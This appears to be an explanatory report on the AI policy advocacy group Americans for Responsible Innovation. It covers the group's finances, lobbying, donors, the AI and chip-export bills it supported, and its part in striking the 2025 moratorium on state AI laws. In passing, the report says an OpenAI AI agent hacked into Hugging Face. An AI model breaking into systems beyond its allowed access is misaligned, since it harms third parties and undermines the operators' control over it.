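# Americans for Responsible Innovation: influence and track record in Washington AI policy

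## What ARI is, and what its filings show about its growth

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies Congress and the executive branch for rules on artificial intelligence. Eric Gastfriend, a health-technology entrepreneur, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded it in late 2023. It began with one unpaid director and no employees, and now has an affiliated charity, about three dozen people listed on its staff page, outside lobbying firms and a political action committee. Its public filings record its money and staff, which reveal little about whether it changed any law.

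### The founders and their aim

ARI first came to public notice in October 2023, when *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on well-funded AI policy groups that had recently set up in the capital. In a job listing, ARI said it aimed to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth startup for addiction treatment with his father, was then funding ARI entirely by himself.

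The public launch followed on March 6, 2024. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) said they wanted to help policymakers build a framework that protects the public from harm while leaving room for innovation. They promised to work with both parties and named three areas of interest: current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security, including export controls; and emerging risks, meaning threats that have only begun to appear and may grow unpredictably as AI improves. This remit is so wide that ARI can sensibly endorse almost any AI bill, and if it endorses many, some will pass regardless of what it does.

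Carson brought the Washington experience. He served two terms in the House, lost a Senate race in 2004 and later worked at the Defense Department. ARI's *Team* page lists him as a former Under Secretary of the Army. He was president of the University of Tulsa when he co-founded ARI. He left that job in May 2025 to lead ARI and its affiliate full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*.

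### Two organizations and the papers they file

The affiliate is the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). The two have different legal forms, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Advocacy with an Impact* page sets out along with their donors. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby without a ceiling in pursuit of its mission, though its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. CRI is a 501(c)(3), or charity. Its donors get the deduction, and in return it must keep its lobbying within limits and stay out of election campaigns. (Roll Call calls CRI the "advocacy affiliate" of ARI, which has the roles backwards.)

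Both kinds of nonprofit file a Form 990, the yearly tax return in which they disclose revenue, spending, staff numbers and top salaries. Each organization files its own, so ARI's return doesn't include money that donors gave to CRI. At the end of 2024 ARI owed CRI $110,283, according to the copy of its return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax filings. On the same return, ARI answered "no" when asked if it was related to any other entity. The IRS test for this depends mostly on control, so two groups can share a website and a president and still count as unrelated.

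The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 also requires groups that employ lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying, which topics they lobbied on, and who did the lobbying.

The terms "preemption" and "must-pass bill" come up constantly in ARI's work. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. ARI has devoted much of its effort to opposing it, especially in the fight over the 2025 moratorium, a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws that the Senate struck from that year's budget bill. A must-pass bill is one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense authorization. Legislators like to attach other measures to such bills because a proposal without enough support to pass alone may pass as part of one.

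### Four meanings of influence

Someone who credits ARI with a bill's passage or defeat may mean any of four things, each needing stronger evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is *activity*, meaning that ARI sent a letter, met a senator's staff or paid for a poll. The letter itself, or a filing, is enough to establish it. The next weakest is *association*, meaning that ARI backed a bill that passed or opposed one that failed. Showing this requires a dated endorsement and a record of the vote, but these don't show that ARI caused the outcome, since popular bills get endorsements from all sides.

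*Contribution* means that ARI's work was one of the causes of the outcome. The evidence has to connect the work to the outcome, such as a legislator or aide saying that a briefing changed a vote, or a clause in the final text matching a draft ARI supplied. An opponent's admission that ARI had influence would be stronger evidence, because opponents have no reason to flatter ARI.

An even stronger claim is that ARI had a *counterfactual effect*, meaning that things would have gone differently without it. A group can contribute to an outcome without having such an effect. Suppose ten groups make the same argument to a wavering senator and persuade him. All ten contributed, but any one of them could have stayed home without changing the vote. Establishing a counterfactual effect requires some idea of what everyone else would have done without ARI. In politics that is usually guesswork, though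 some guesses are much better than others.

ARI's own account of the moratorium fight mixes these claims. ARI describes its activity, reporting that it gathered over 25,000 signatures and coordinated a letter from 260 state lawmakers. It then states that the moratorium would probably have passed without the work of ARI and other advocacy organizations. This counterfactual claim could be true of the organizations together but false of ARI alone, so it does not establish that the result was "ARI's win," as ARI describes it.

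### Growth in the tax returns

ARI was a very different organization in its second Form 990 than in its first. The figures below come from the copies on Siviq and cover ARI alone.

| | September–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $501,673 | $5,244,469 |
| Spending | $23,064 | $2,592,128 |
| Employees | 0 | 8 |
| Year-end net assets free of donor restrictions | $478,609 | $30,427 |
| Year-end net assets under donor restrictions | $0 | $3,100,000 |

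In 2023, Gastfriend was ARI's sole director and worked full time without pay. The group spent money only on outside fees, web hosting and small office costs.

Revenue then rose more than tenfold, but this overstates the growth because the first return covers only four months and $3.1 million of the 2024 revenue, nearly three fifths, was pledges that donors had not yet paid. ARI uses accrual accounting, so it records a firm pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives later. Donors had also attached conditions to that $3.1 million. Such conditions may tie a gift to a particular purpose or to a later year.

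Excluding pledges, ARI took in about $2.1 million in 2024 and spent $2.6 million, using up nearly all of its savings from 2023. It finished December with around $265,000 in cash and savings, roughly five weeks of spending at the year's average rate. The $2.65 million surplus on its return came from pledges for future budgets. ARI entered 2025 with secure prospects, assuming the donors paid, but it had not yet been a rich organization in any year these returns cover.

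Most of the spending went on staff, particularly people with experience of Congress. Salaries and benefits came to $1.35 million. Doug Calidas, the senior vice president of government affairs and a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, received $463,054 in pay and benefits. Satya Thallam, who held the same title from May and had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee, received $268,711. Gastfriend, by then on the payroll as executive director, received $260,860. Carson, who was also running a university, worked ten hours a week for ARI and drew no salary from it.

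ARI also paid $467,500 in lobbying fees to two outside firms, $240,000 to Navigators Global and $227,500 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. It paid the law firm DLA Piper another $118,000 as an advocacy and policy consultant. The two lobbying firms' fees and the two senior lobbyists' pay made up about 46 percent of ARI's 2024 spending. A senior vice president's job includes work other than lobbying, so this share reflects ARI's priorities more than its lobbying in the legal sense.

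ARI's own breakdown of its program costs also suggests that in its first full year it relied mainly on a few well-connected people talking to officials and their staff, with some research to support them. It spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, $542,000 on policy research, and $180,000 on communications and coalition-building. Advertising came to $6,197. The signature drives and voter calls that ARI later described as central to its campaigns would have needed a different budget.

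The best source on staff since then is the undated Americans for Responsible Innovation team page. It lists 36 people, including both founders. About half have policy or research titles, and five work in government affairs, including Calidas; Thallam is no longer listed. Comparing 36 with the eight employees of 2024 somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the page does not separate ARI's employees from CRI's. Even so, an increase this large is hard to explain by how staff are counted. The page also names seven outside advisers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. They have no formal say in ARI's decisions, and their involvement is evidence of ARI's standing with experts, not with legislators.

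### What ARI spends on lobbying

ARI's federal lobbying registration took effect on March 11, 2024, five days after the launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July to September of that year. The report lists Calidas and Thallam as the lobbyists and shows that they contacted both the House and the Senate. The topics are vague, as they often are in these reports: "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, plus AI matters in one of the spending bills for the 2025 fiscal year. The report is thin evidence even of ARI's activity, since it doesn't show which senators ARI approached or what it asked of them.

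Adding outside firms' reports to ARI's when calculating a yearly total counts the firms' fees twice. An organization with its own lobbyists should include payments to outside firms in its quarterly figure, but the firms register separately and report the same fees as income. If ARI spread its $467,500 in outside fees evenly from March to December 2024, about $140,000 of the $230,000 it reported for the third quarter went to the firms and would be counted twice.

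This is the main reason to be wary of the $2.81 million that Legis1, a political data service, gives as ARI's total lobbying spending since April 2024. Legis1 does not explain how it calculated the total. It also lists $980,000 in payments to three outside firms, and if it added that amount to ARI's own reported spending, the true figure is nearer $1.8 million. Either figure is plausible for a group that spent $2.6 million on all its work in 2024 and was still growing.

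Other details on the page also look unreliable. Legis1 gives $140,000 as ARI's spending on Navigators Global, but ARI's tax return lists $240,000 in lobbying fees to that firm for 2024 alone. Legis1 also describes the two lobbyists at ARI's newest firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, as having "no prior congressional experience", and infers from this that ARI was choosing technical expertise over connections. The firm's official *Lobbying Registration* contradicts this. Jonathan Hale had been general counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and senior counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee. Narda Jones had also worked for Cantwell and the committee before becoming chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. ARI was hiring for access to Congress, as it had in 2024. The form also dates the start of the work to November 19, 2025, while Legis1 gives January 2026.

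The $230,000 quarterly figure is therefore reliable, while the $2.81 million total indicates an order of magnitude at most. Even an accurate total would omit part of ARI's work, because ARI reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definition of lobbying. That definition covers contacts with federal officials and preparation for them, but excludes appeals to the public and lobbying of state governments.

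Election spending is also separate. ARI has its own political action committee, a fund through which an organization can give to candidates. ARI PAC (2026) filed a report with the Federal Election Commission covering May 14 to June 3, 2026. This committee is distinct from Public First Action, the much more ambitious political group that Carson co-founded in 2025.

### Who pays

Most of the $500,100 in gifts that ARI received in 2023 may well have come from Gastfriend, judging by what he told Matsakis that October. The public copies of the tax returns omit donors' names, so this can't be checked. At the launch in 2024, Carson and Gastfriend described ARI's funders as individuals who shared their concerns, and said the lack of industry money guarded against conflicts of interest.

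ARI has since gained institutional backers, including Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, which it lists alongside both founders, their wives and the individual donor Steve Newman. CRI's separate list also includes Open Philanthropy and Newman, and adds the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Laidir Foundation and Founders Pledge, which also recommends ARI to other donors. ARI does not say how much any of them gave. Who pledged the $3.1 million is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether ARI depends on one large donor or several.

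Both organizations refuse money from companies and foreign governments, and ARI says it runs independently of its donors. By ARI's account, then, no AI company pays for its lobbying. The rule does allow money from people who made their fortunes at companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Omidyar Network is named after eBay's founder. ARI's opponents have drawn particular attention to the Moskovitz connection.

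### Into the states

On September 10, 2026, ARI launched a program to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states, according to a report in The Hill summarized on ARI's *In the News* page. ARI had worked with state legislators before, but largely to get them to sign letters to Congress, whereas the new program aims to influence state policy itself. This fits ARI's opposition to preemption, since protecting the states' right to pass AI laws achieves little if few of them pass any. The program will also make ARI's lobbying harder to track, because each state has its own disclosure rules, some of them lax, and ARI's federal reports will not include what it spends on lobbying in the states.

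## The bills ARI backed: which advanced and which stalled

ARI publicly supported all six bills in the table below. One has become law, two others have passed the Senate (one as part of a larger bill), and three have no recorded floor vote. ARI campaigned for months for the first bill, but the public record of its work on the last three contains little beyond statements of support.

| Bill | What it does or would do | ARI's part | Furthest recorded step |
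|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent; makes platforms remove them | Coalition letters, legal memo, petition, voter calls | Law, May 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Gives the government's AI testing institute a basis in statute | Coalition letters in 2024; endorsement in 2026 | Senate committee approval, 2024; reintroduction, February 2026 |
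| GAIN AI Act | Gives US buyers first call on advanced AI chips | Joint letter to Congress | Senate passage in the defense bill, October 2025; absent from the final text |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports | Endorsement | Senate passage, May 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Requires federal evaluation before the release of the most powerful AI models | Statement of praise | Introduction, September 2025 |
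| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires large AI companies to be able to shut down their models | Statement of support | Introduction, July 2026 |

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, now law, makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of a person without that person's consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving notice of it. The person asking for removal must state in good faith that the image was published without consent and give the platform enough information to find it. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill. María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, championed it in the House.

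The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act twice. After the first vote, in December 2024, the House was due to pass it as part of a year-end spending package, but that plan collapsed after Elon Musk attacked the package. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2025, unanimously. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49–1 on April 8, and House leaders scheduled a floor vote for April 28 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. President Trump signed the bill in May. Etienne's *President Signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, ARI's announcement, described support in both chambers as near-unanimous.

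Americans for Responsible Innovation describes itself as "at the center of this fight" and says its advocacy "ensured" that the bill passed both chambers. The timing casts doubt on that claim for the Senate. ARI and Encode, another AI advocacy group, announced a petition on a Wednesday in December 2024 and sent a letter to House leaders the next day. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* that the Senate had already passed the bill earlier that week. ARI could have helped privately before then, and Calidas, Klobuchar's former chief of staff, was well placed to do so. A single senator can block a bill that needs unanimous consent, so one private conversation might have mattered, but nobody has described one.

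ARI's visible work was in the House, where many others also backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Axios' *Tech groups back bills to fight harmful AI imagery* (2024) reported that the December letter had 27 signatories. ARI, Encode and the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN organized another letter in March 2025. By ARI's count, it also gathered thousands of voter signatures and coordinated hundreds of calls to lawmakers' offices. But a separate letter, led by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, had more than 185 signatories. Meta, Google, Amazon and X, which all run services of the kind the law regulates, also urged the House to pass the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. Melania Trump went to the Capitol to endorse it, and her husband praised it in an address to Congress. ARI's own *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Letter* (2025) cited the support of "the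 very companies that it would cover" as a reason to pass it. That support was a good argument for the bill, but it makes ARI's account of a victory over Big Tech hard to accept.

ARI's best claim to have contributed is a legal memo it commissioned to defend the bill's constitutionality. The memo's author was Slade Bond, a Justice Department official under President Biden and a former antitrust staffer for House Democrats. Committee members received it the afternoon before their vote. Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025) reported that the memo was mainly for Democrats who might hesitate to back the bill, at a time when many in the party were angry about Trump's influence over legislation. Bond was a shrewd choice because these Democrats knew and respected him. But the bill would have cleared the committee without the memo, since Republicans held the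 majority and already supported it. The memo may have widened the margin, which would have helped because the bill needed a two-thirds vote on the floor. No legislator has publicly said the memo changed their vote.

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, offers a rough comparison. It passed the Senate in July 2024, and ARI's letter and petition that December supported it and the TAKE IT DOWN Act equally, yet it was still not law when Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The comparison is only rough because ARI put more work into the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. But the White House did too, and its efforts seem a much likelier explanation for the difference than ARI's.

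### The free-speech objections

The law's critics were concerned about how platforms would respond to a legal duty to remove images within 48 hours. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the deadline would push platforms toward automated filters, which tend to delete lawful material too, and that the removal system was therefore probably unconstitutional. Other civil-society groups and security experts wanted an exemption for encrypted services. Because companies can't read encrypted messages, these critics feared that the services could comply only by adding invasive monitoring. Committee Democrats offered several amendments, including one to protect constitutional speech, but none passed.

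In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bond (2025) replied that the First Amendment has never protected every kind of content. The Supreme Court allows laws against obscenity, child sexual abuse material and speech that is integral to a crime. Bond also pointed to a 2022 federal law that lets victims sue anyone who discloses their intimate images. The law had led to scores of cases, and no court had treated it as an unconstitutional restriction of speech.

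These arguments are strong for the criminal ban but much weaker for the removal duty, because a lawsuit against the person who shared an image gives a platform no reason to delete anyone else's lawful post. Bond told the committee that the bill had clear exceptions for lawful content, but a platform facing a deadline may still find it easier to delete a doubtful image than to work out whether an exception applies. The precedents don't show how often this happens.

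ARI calls the act "the most significant federal AI safety law enacted in the United States". The law fits that category if "AI safety" means protecting people from harm done with AI, since generative AI lets almost anyone make a convincing fake from a single clothed photograph. But researchers and legislators often use the term more narrowly to mean making AI systems themselves safe through testing, security and limits on what they can do. The act requires none of these measures. Its duties fall on people who publish images and on the platforms that host them, and they apply equally to real photographs. ARI's description at the signing, "the first major law governing harms from generative AI", is easier to defend.

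### The campaign for the AI Safety Institute

ARI's broadest coalition supported establishing the US AI Safety Institute in statute, but Congress passed no law to do so. The institute was a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, that tested advanced AI models and worked on standards for them. The Biden administration had created it without an act of Congress, so a later administration could close it the same way.

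ARI found an unusual partner in the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) announced in July that more than 45 organizations, companies and universities had joined ARI and ITI in a letter to the relevant committees. By October, ARI and ITI had over 60 signatories for a letter to the leaders of both chambers. Amazon was among the companies that joined the effort. The Future of AI Innovation Act had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act had cleared the House Science Committee, so both bills were ready for a vote.

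Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both had to be reintroduced. The institute survived without them, though the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety." In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would now authorize CAISI. Carson endorsed the bill (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026).

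Companies had little reason to object to any of this because the institute's standards were voluntary. Another 2026 proposal, the American Leadership in AI Act, would write CAISI into law with $10 million in funding. ARI responded by going beyond voluntary standards, saying that a national framework should begin with mandatory testing. That position is harder for trade associations to support, so ARI will probably have fewer corporate allies than it had in 2024.

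### Chip exports

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialized chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts their sale to China. ARI has argued for tighter restrictions and better enforcement. This position has support in both parties, but a powerful person in the White House is skeptical of it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from the Republican senator Mike Rounds, would reward people who report illegal exports to the bureau and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, shows that the House received it the next day and held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee. No later House action is on record. The House's own version had cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee 43–1 in April, which suggests that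 a lack of floor time is a bigger obstacle than a lack of votes. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* calls it "ARI-endorsed legislation". This shows only that ARI was associated with the bill, and ARI deserves some credit for not claiming more.

ARI did more to support the GAIN AI Act, but the effort failed. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In September 2025, Carson joined Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, in urging Congress to keep the measure in the annual defense bill. *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (Carson and Cass, 2025) argued that American companies, universities and start-ups should not have to wait behind foreign competitors when supply is short. In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest line,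 were booked out for about a year.

According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, which the administration thought would undermine its plan to fill world markets with American chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* also argued that the bill would damage the lead it was supposed to protect. The Senate still included the measure in the defense bill it passed in October, as ARI had asked. The House version never contained it, however, and negotiators left it out when they merged the two bills that December.

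ARI has also lobbied the Commerce Department directly, but its letter about Nvidia's H20 chip came too late to prompt the export restrictions that followed. On April 11, 2025, ARI asked the department to restrict exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and of which Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth. The department confirmed new licensing requirements on April 15, and MacKenzie noted the recent letter in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. But Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it of the requirement on April 9, two days before ARI wrote.

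That summer the administration moved to drop the policy and let H20 sales resume, despite objections from ARI, American Compass and a group of national security experts. In December 2025 it announced it would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200, so objections to selling China the H20 apply even more strongly to them. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip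 Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers must still pass the package.

If lawmakers pass the bill, ARI can reasonably claim to have been on the winning side, though on softer terms than it sought in 2025, since the H200 would remain available to China case by case. It will be difficult to show that the bill passed because of ARI, as lawmakers have had other reasons to act, including a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described a November rule on chip exports as the first policy response to the scandal.

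### Rules for frontier developers

Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The bills that would regulate them most directly have moved least.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Reason (2025) that the bill was "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." That description is fair, because the bill is meant to hold back a model until its developer has complied. Carson praised the bill as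 "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability, though that is slightly short of an endorsement.

ARI supported the AI Kill Switch Act more clearly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, report certain incidents and preserve forensic records. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control over a model, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Other AI safety groups, including ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, also backed the bill.

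By mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote and Lieu was publicly promoting the kill switch bill, but neither effort had a vote scheduled. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators in both parties said that nothing would move, in the same week that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). ARI's failure to get a vote is little evidence about its skill, since the company heads' pleas didn't produce one either.

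ARI published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August, after security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The plan would regulate only a handful of well-funded developers. Among other things, these developers would have to regularly and confidentially tell the government how far they have automated AI research. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

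Its treatment of state law is the most carefully negotiated part. A company that met the federal rules would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, but states could still pass stricter ones. Companies would avoid some duplicate paperwork but would not get what supporters of preemption most want, protection from stricter state laws. This design is consistent with ARI's opposition to preemption, but it gives industry little reason to bargain.

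ARI has also sought White House action that doesn't require a vote. In July 2026, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, led a letter asking Trump to investigate OpenAI, with help from independent auditors, after one of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and data. On September 9, more than two dozen groups from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. ARI lists that letter among its news coverage. Neither letter has a documented result, and Trump made his "hoax" remark five days after the second.

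### Narrow bills and the president's position

ARI has done better with narrow bills than with rules for frontier developers, but the pattern is weak because it rests on one signed law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The GAIN AI Act was also narrow, and it failed. So did the even narrower proposal to authorize the AI Safety Institute, despite industry support. The kill switch bill is less than five months old and too new to judge, since even the TAKE IT DOWN Act needed a second Congress to pass.

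The clearest outcomes match the president's position more closely than they match the breadth of the bills. Trump championed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it passed. His adviser fought the GAIN AI Act, and it was dropped from the defense bill. Trump scorned the case for regulating frontier AI, and bills to do so have stalled. The administration tightened and loosened chip rules on its own schedule. ARI has shown it can assemble respectable coalitions for bills that already have powerful supporters, but it has yet to get a bill enacted over the White House's opposition.

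## ARI's part in defeating the 2025 moratorium and later attempts

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has beaten the White House at least once, when the Senate voted 99–1 in the early hours of July 1, 2025, to strike a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. ARI claims that the ban "likely would have passed" without it and other advocacy organizations. The evidence supports that claim fairly well for the opponents as a group, but much less well for ARI alone.

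### How a ban on state laws entered a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules in May 2024. A year later, House Republicans put a version of it into the budget bill. On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved text that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The full House passed the bill that month by a single vote, after little public discussion of the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted on June 3 that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

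In the Senate, the ban was subject to the Byrd Rule. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule keeps the majority from adding unrelated policy to such a bill. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reviews each provision and rejects any that has too little to do with the budget. A flat ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money, so it would probably have failed this review.

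Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants. States would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which extends internet access to underserved areas. The parliamentarian accepted this version on June 21. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Jason Van Beek, a longtime Senate aide who now lobbies for the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had never seen such a ruling.

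Tying the ban to BEAD created a new problem because the program already held about $42 billion that states were counting on. Cruz's wording might have let the Commerce Department take that money back from states that kept their AI laws, even if they wanted none of the new funds. Opponents warned of this, and on June 26 the parliamentarian reopened her decision. The revised text put the older money at risk only for states that accepted some of the new $500 million. The offer was still most tempting and most dangerous for poor rural states. Montana and New York stood to receive similar BEAD totals, but Montana's equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. The ban would have put the most pressure on states that Republicans governed, though many Republicans wanted it as a check on California.

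### The deal with Blackburn

Democrats held 47 seats and were expected to vote together, so opponents needed four Republicans to strike the ban. By June 26 they had three likely ones: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn, who had asked the majority leader, John Thune, to remove it. Blackburn had her own reasons to oppose the ban, since her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices without consent, and she had long campaigned for a federal Kids Online Safety Act.

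On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Politico reported that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance her children's bill. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, argued in an analysis published that night that the exemption might not protect the laws it was written for, because a law written specifically for AI burdens AI by design. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

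Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how conservative commentators also fought the compromise on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a lawyer close to the administration, attacked it on Bannon's show, and Davis said their listeners contacted senators' offices 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn to promise her his audience's support, while Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn publicly abandoned the deal. An hour later she filed an amendment to strike the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins of Maine then became the fourth Republican against the ban. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it in public.

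The final vote is a poor guide to how close the contest was. Once the ban had lost its majority, no senator gained by defending it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the ban's most vocal supporters, said that Republican leaders used the vote to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. They intended a 100–0 result, but Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for the other side, as quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. He had an interest in describing the loss as narrow, but some of the ban's opponents also thought the contest was close. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz thought the compromise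 could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it.

### Where ARI's work falls on the timeline

| 2025 | In Congress | ARI's documented actions |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | House committee approves the ten-year ban | |
| June 3 | Greene comes out against it | Letter from 260 state lawmakers |
| June 21 | Parliamentarian accepts Cruz's version | |
| June 26 | Blackburn, Hawley and Paul's request becomes public; parliamentarian reopens her ruling | Press conference with Republican state lawmakers; research and over 25,000 petition signatures by this date |
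| June 29 | Blackburn and Cruz make their deal | |
| June 30 | Blackburn abandons it | Letter from over 130 groups |
| July 1 | Senate strikes the ban | |

The June 3 letter from state lawmakers was ARI's most impressive piece of organizing, though *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* also names Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense and the Transparency Coalition as organizers. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that the signatories came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. Months later, Matsui (2025) cited the 260 lawmakers in a congressional letter against the next attempt.

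Eight Republican legislators from six states, including Bo Watson of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, appeared at the press conference. The event can't have prompted Blackburn's request to Thune, because Punchbowl News had already reported it that morning.

Nearly all of ARI's visible work came before Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, and did not prevent it. That work may, however, have helped make the ban so awkward for Republicans that Cruz had to bargain for her vote. The only documented action aimed at the compromise itself is a June 30 letter whose lead signatories were Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI. The signatories argued that the exemptions would protect neither child-safety laws nor the ELVIS Act.

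Blackburn gave much the same reason for backing out, saying the deal could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". This similarity is the best evidence that ARI contributed to her decision, but LawAI had made the argument first and Cantwell was making it too. By 2 p.m. on Monday a lobbyist had already heard that Blackburn would move to strike the ban, and the public record doesn't show whether the groups' letter reached her before then.

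### Would the ban have passed without ARI?

Participants and reporters disagree about who deserves the credit. Axios's account of how advocates won doesn't mention ARI, though its long list of the moratorium's opponents includes state legislators and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. ARI had helped organize letters from both the legislators and the groups. The Markup quoted Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who pointed to pressure from a wide range of groups. These included the Teamsters and the National Association of Evangelicals.

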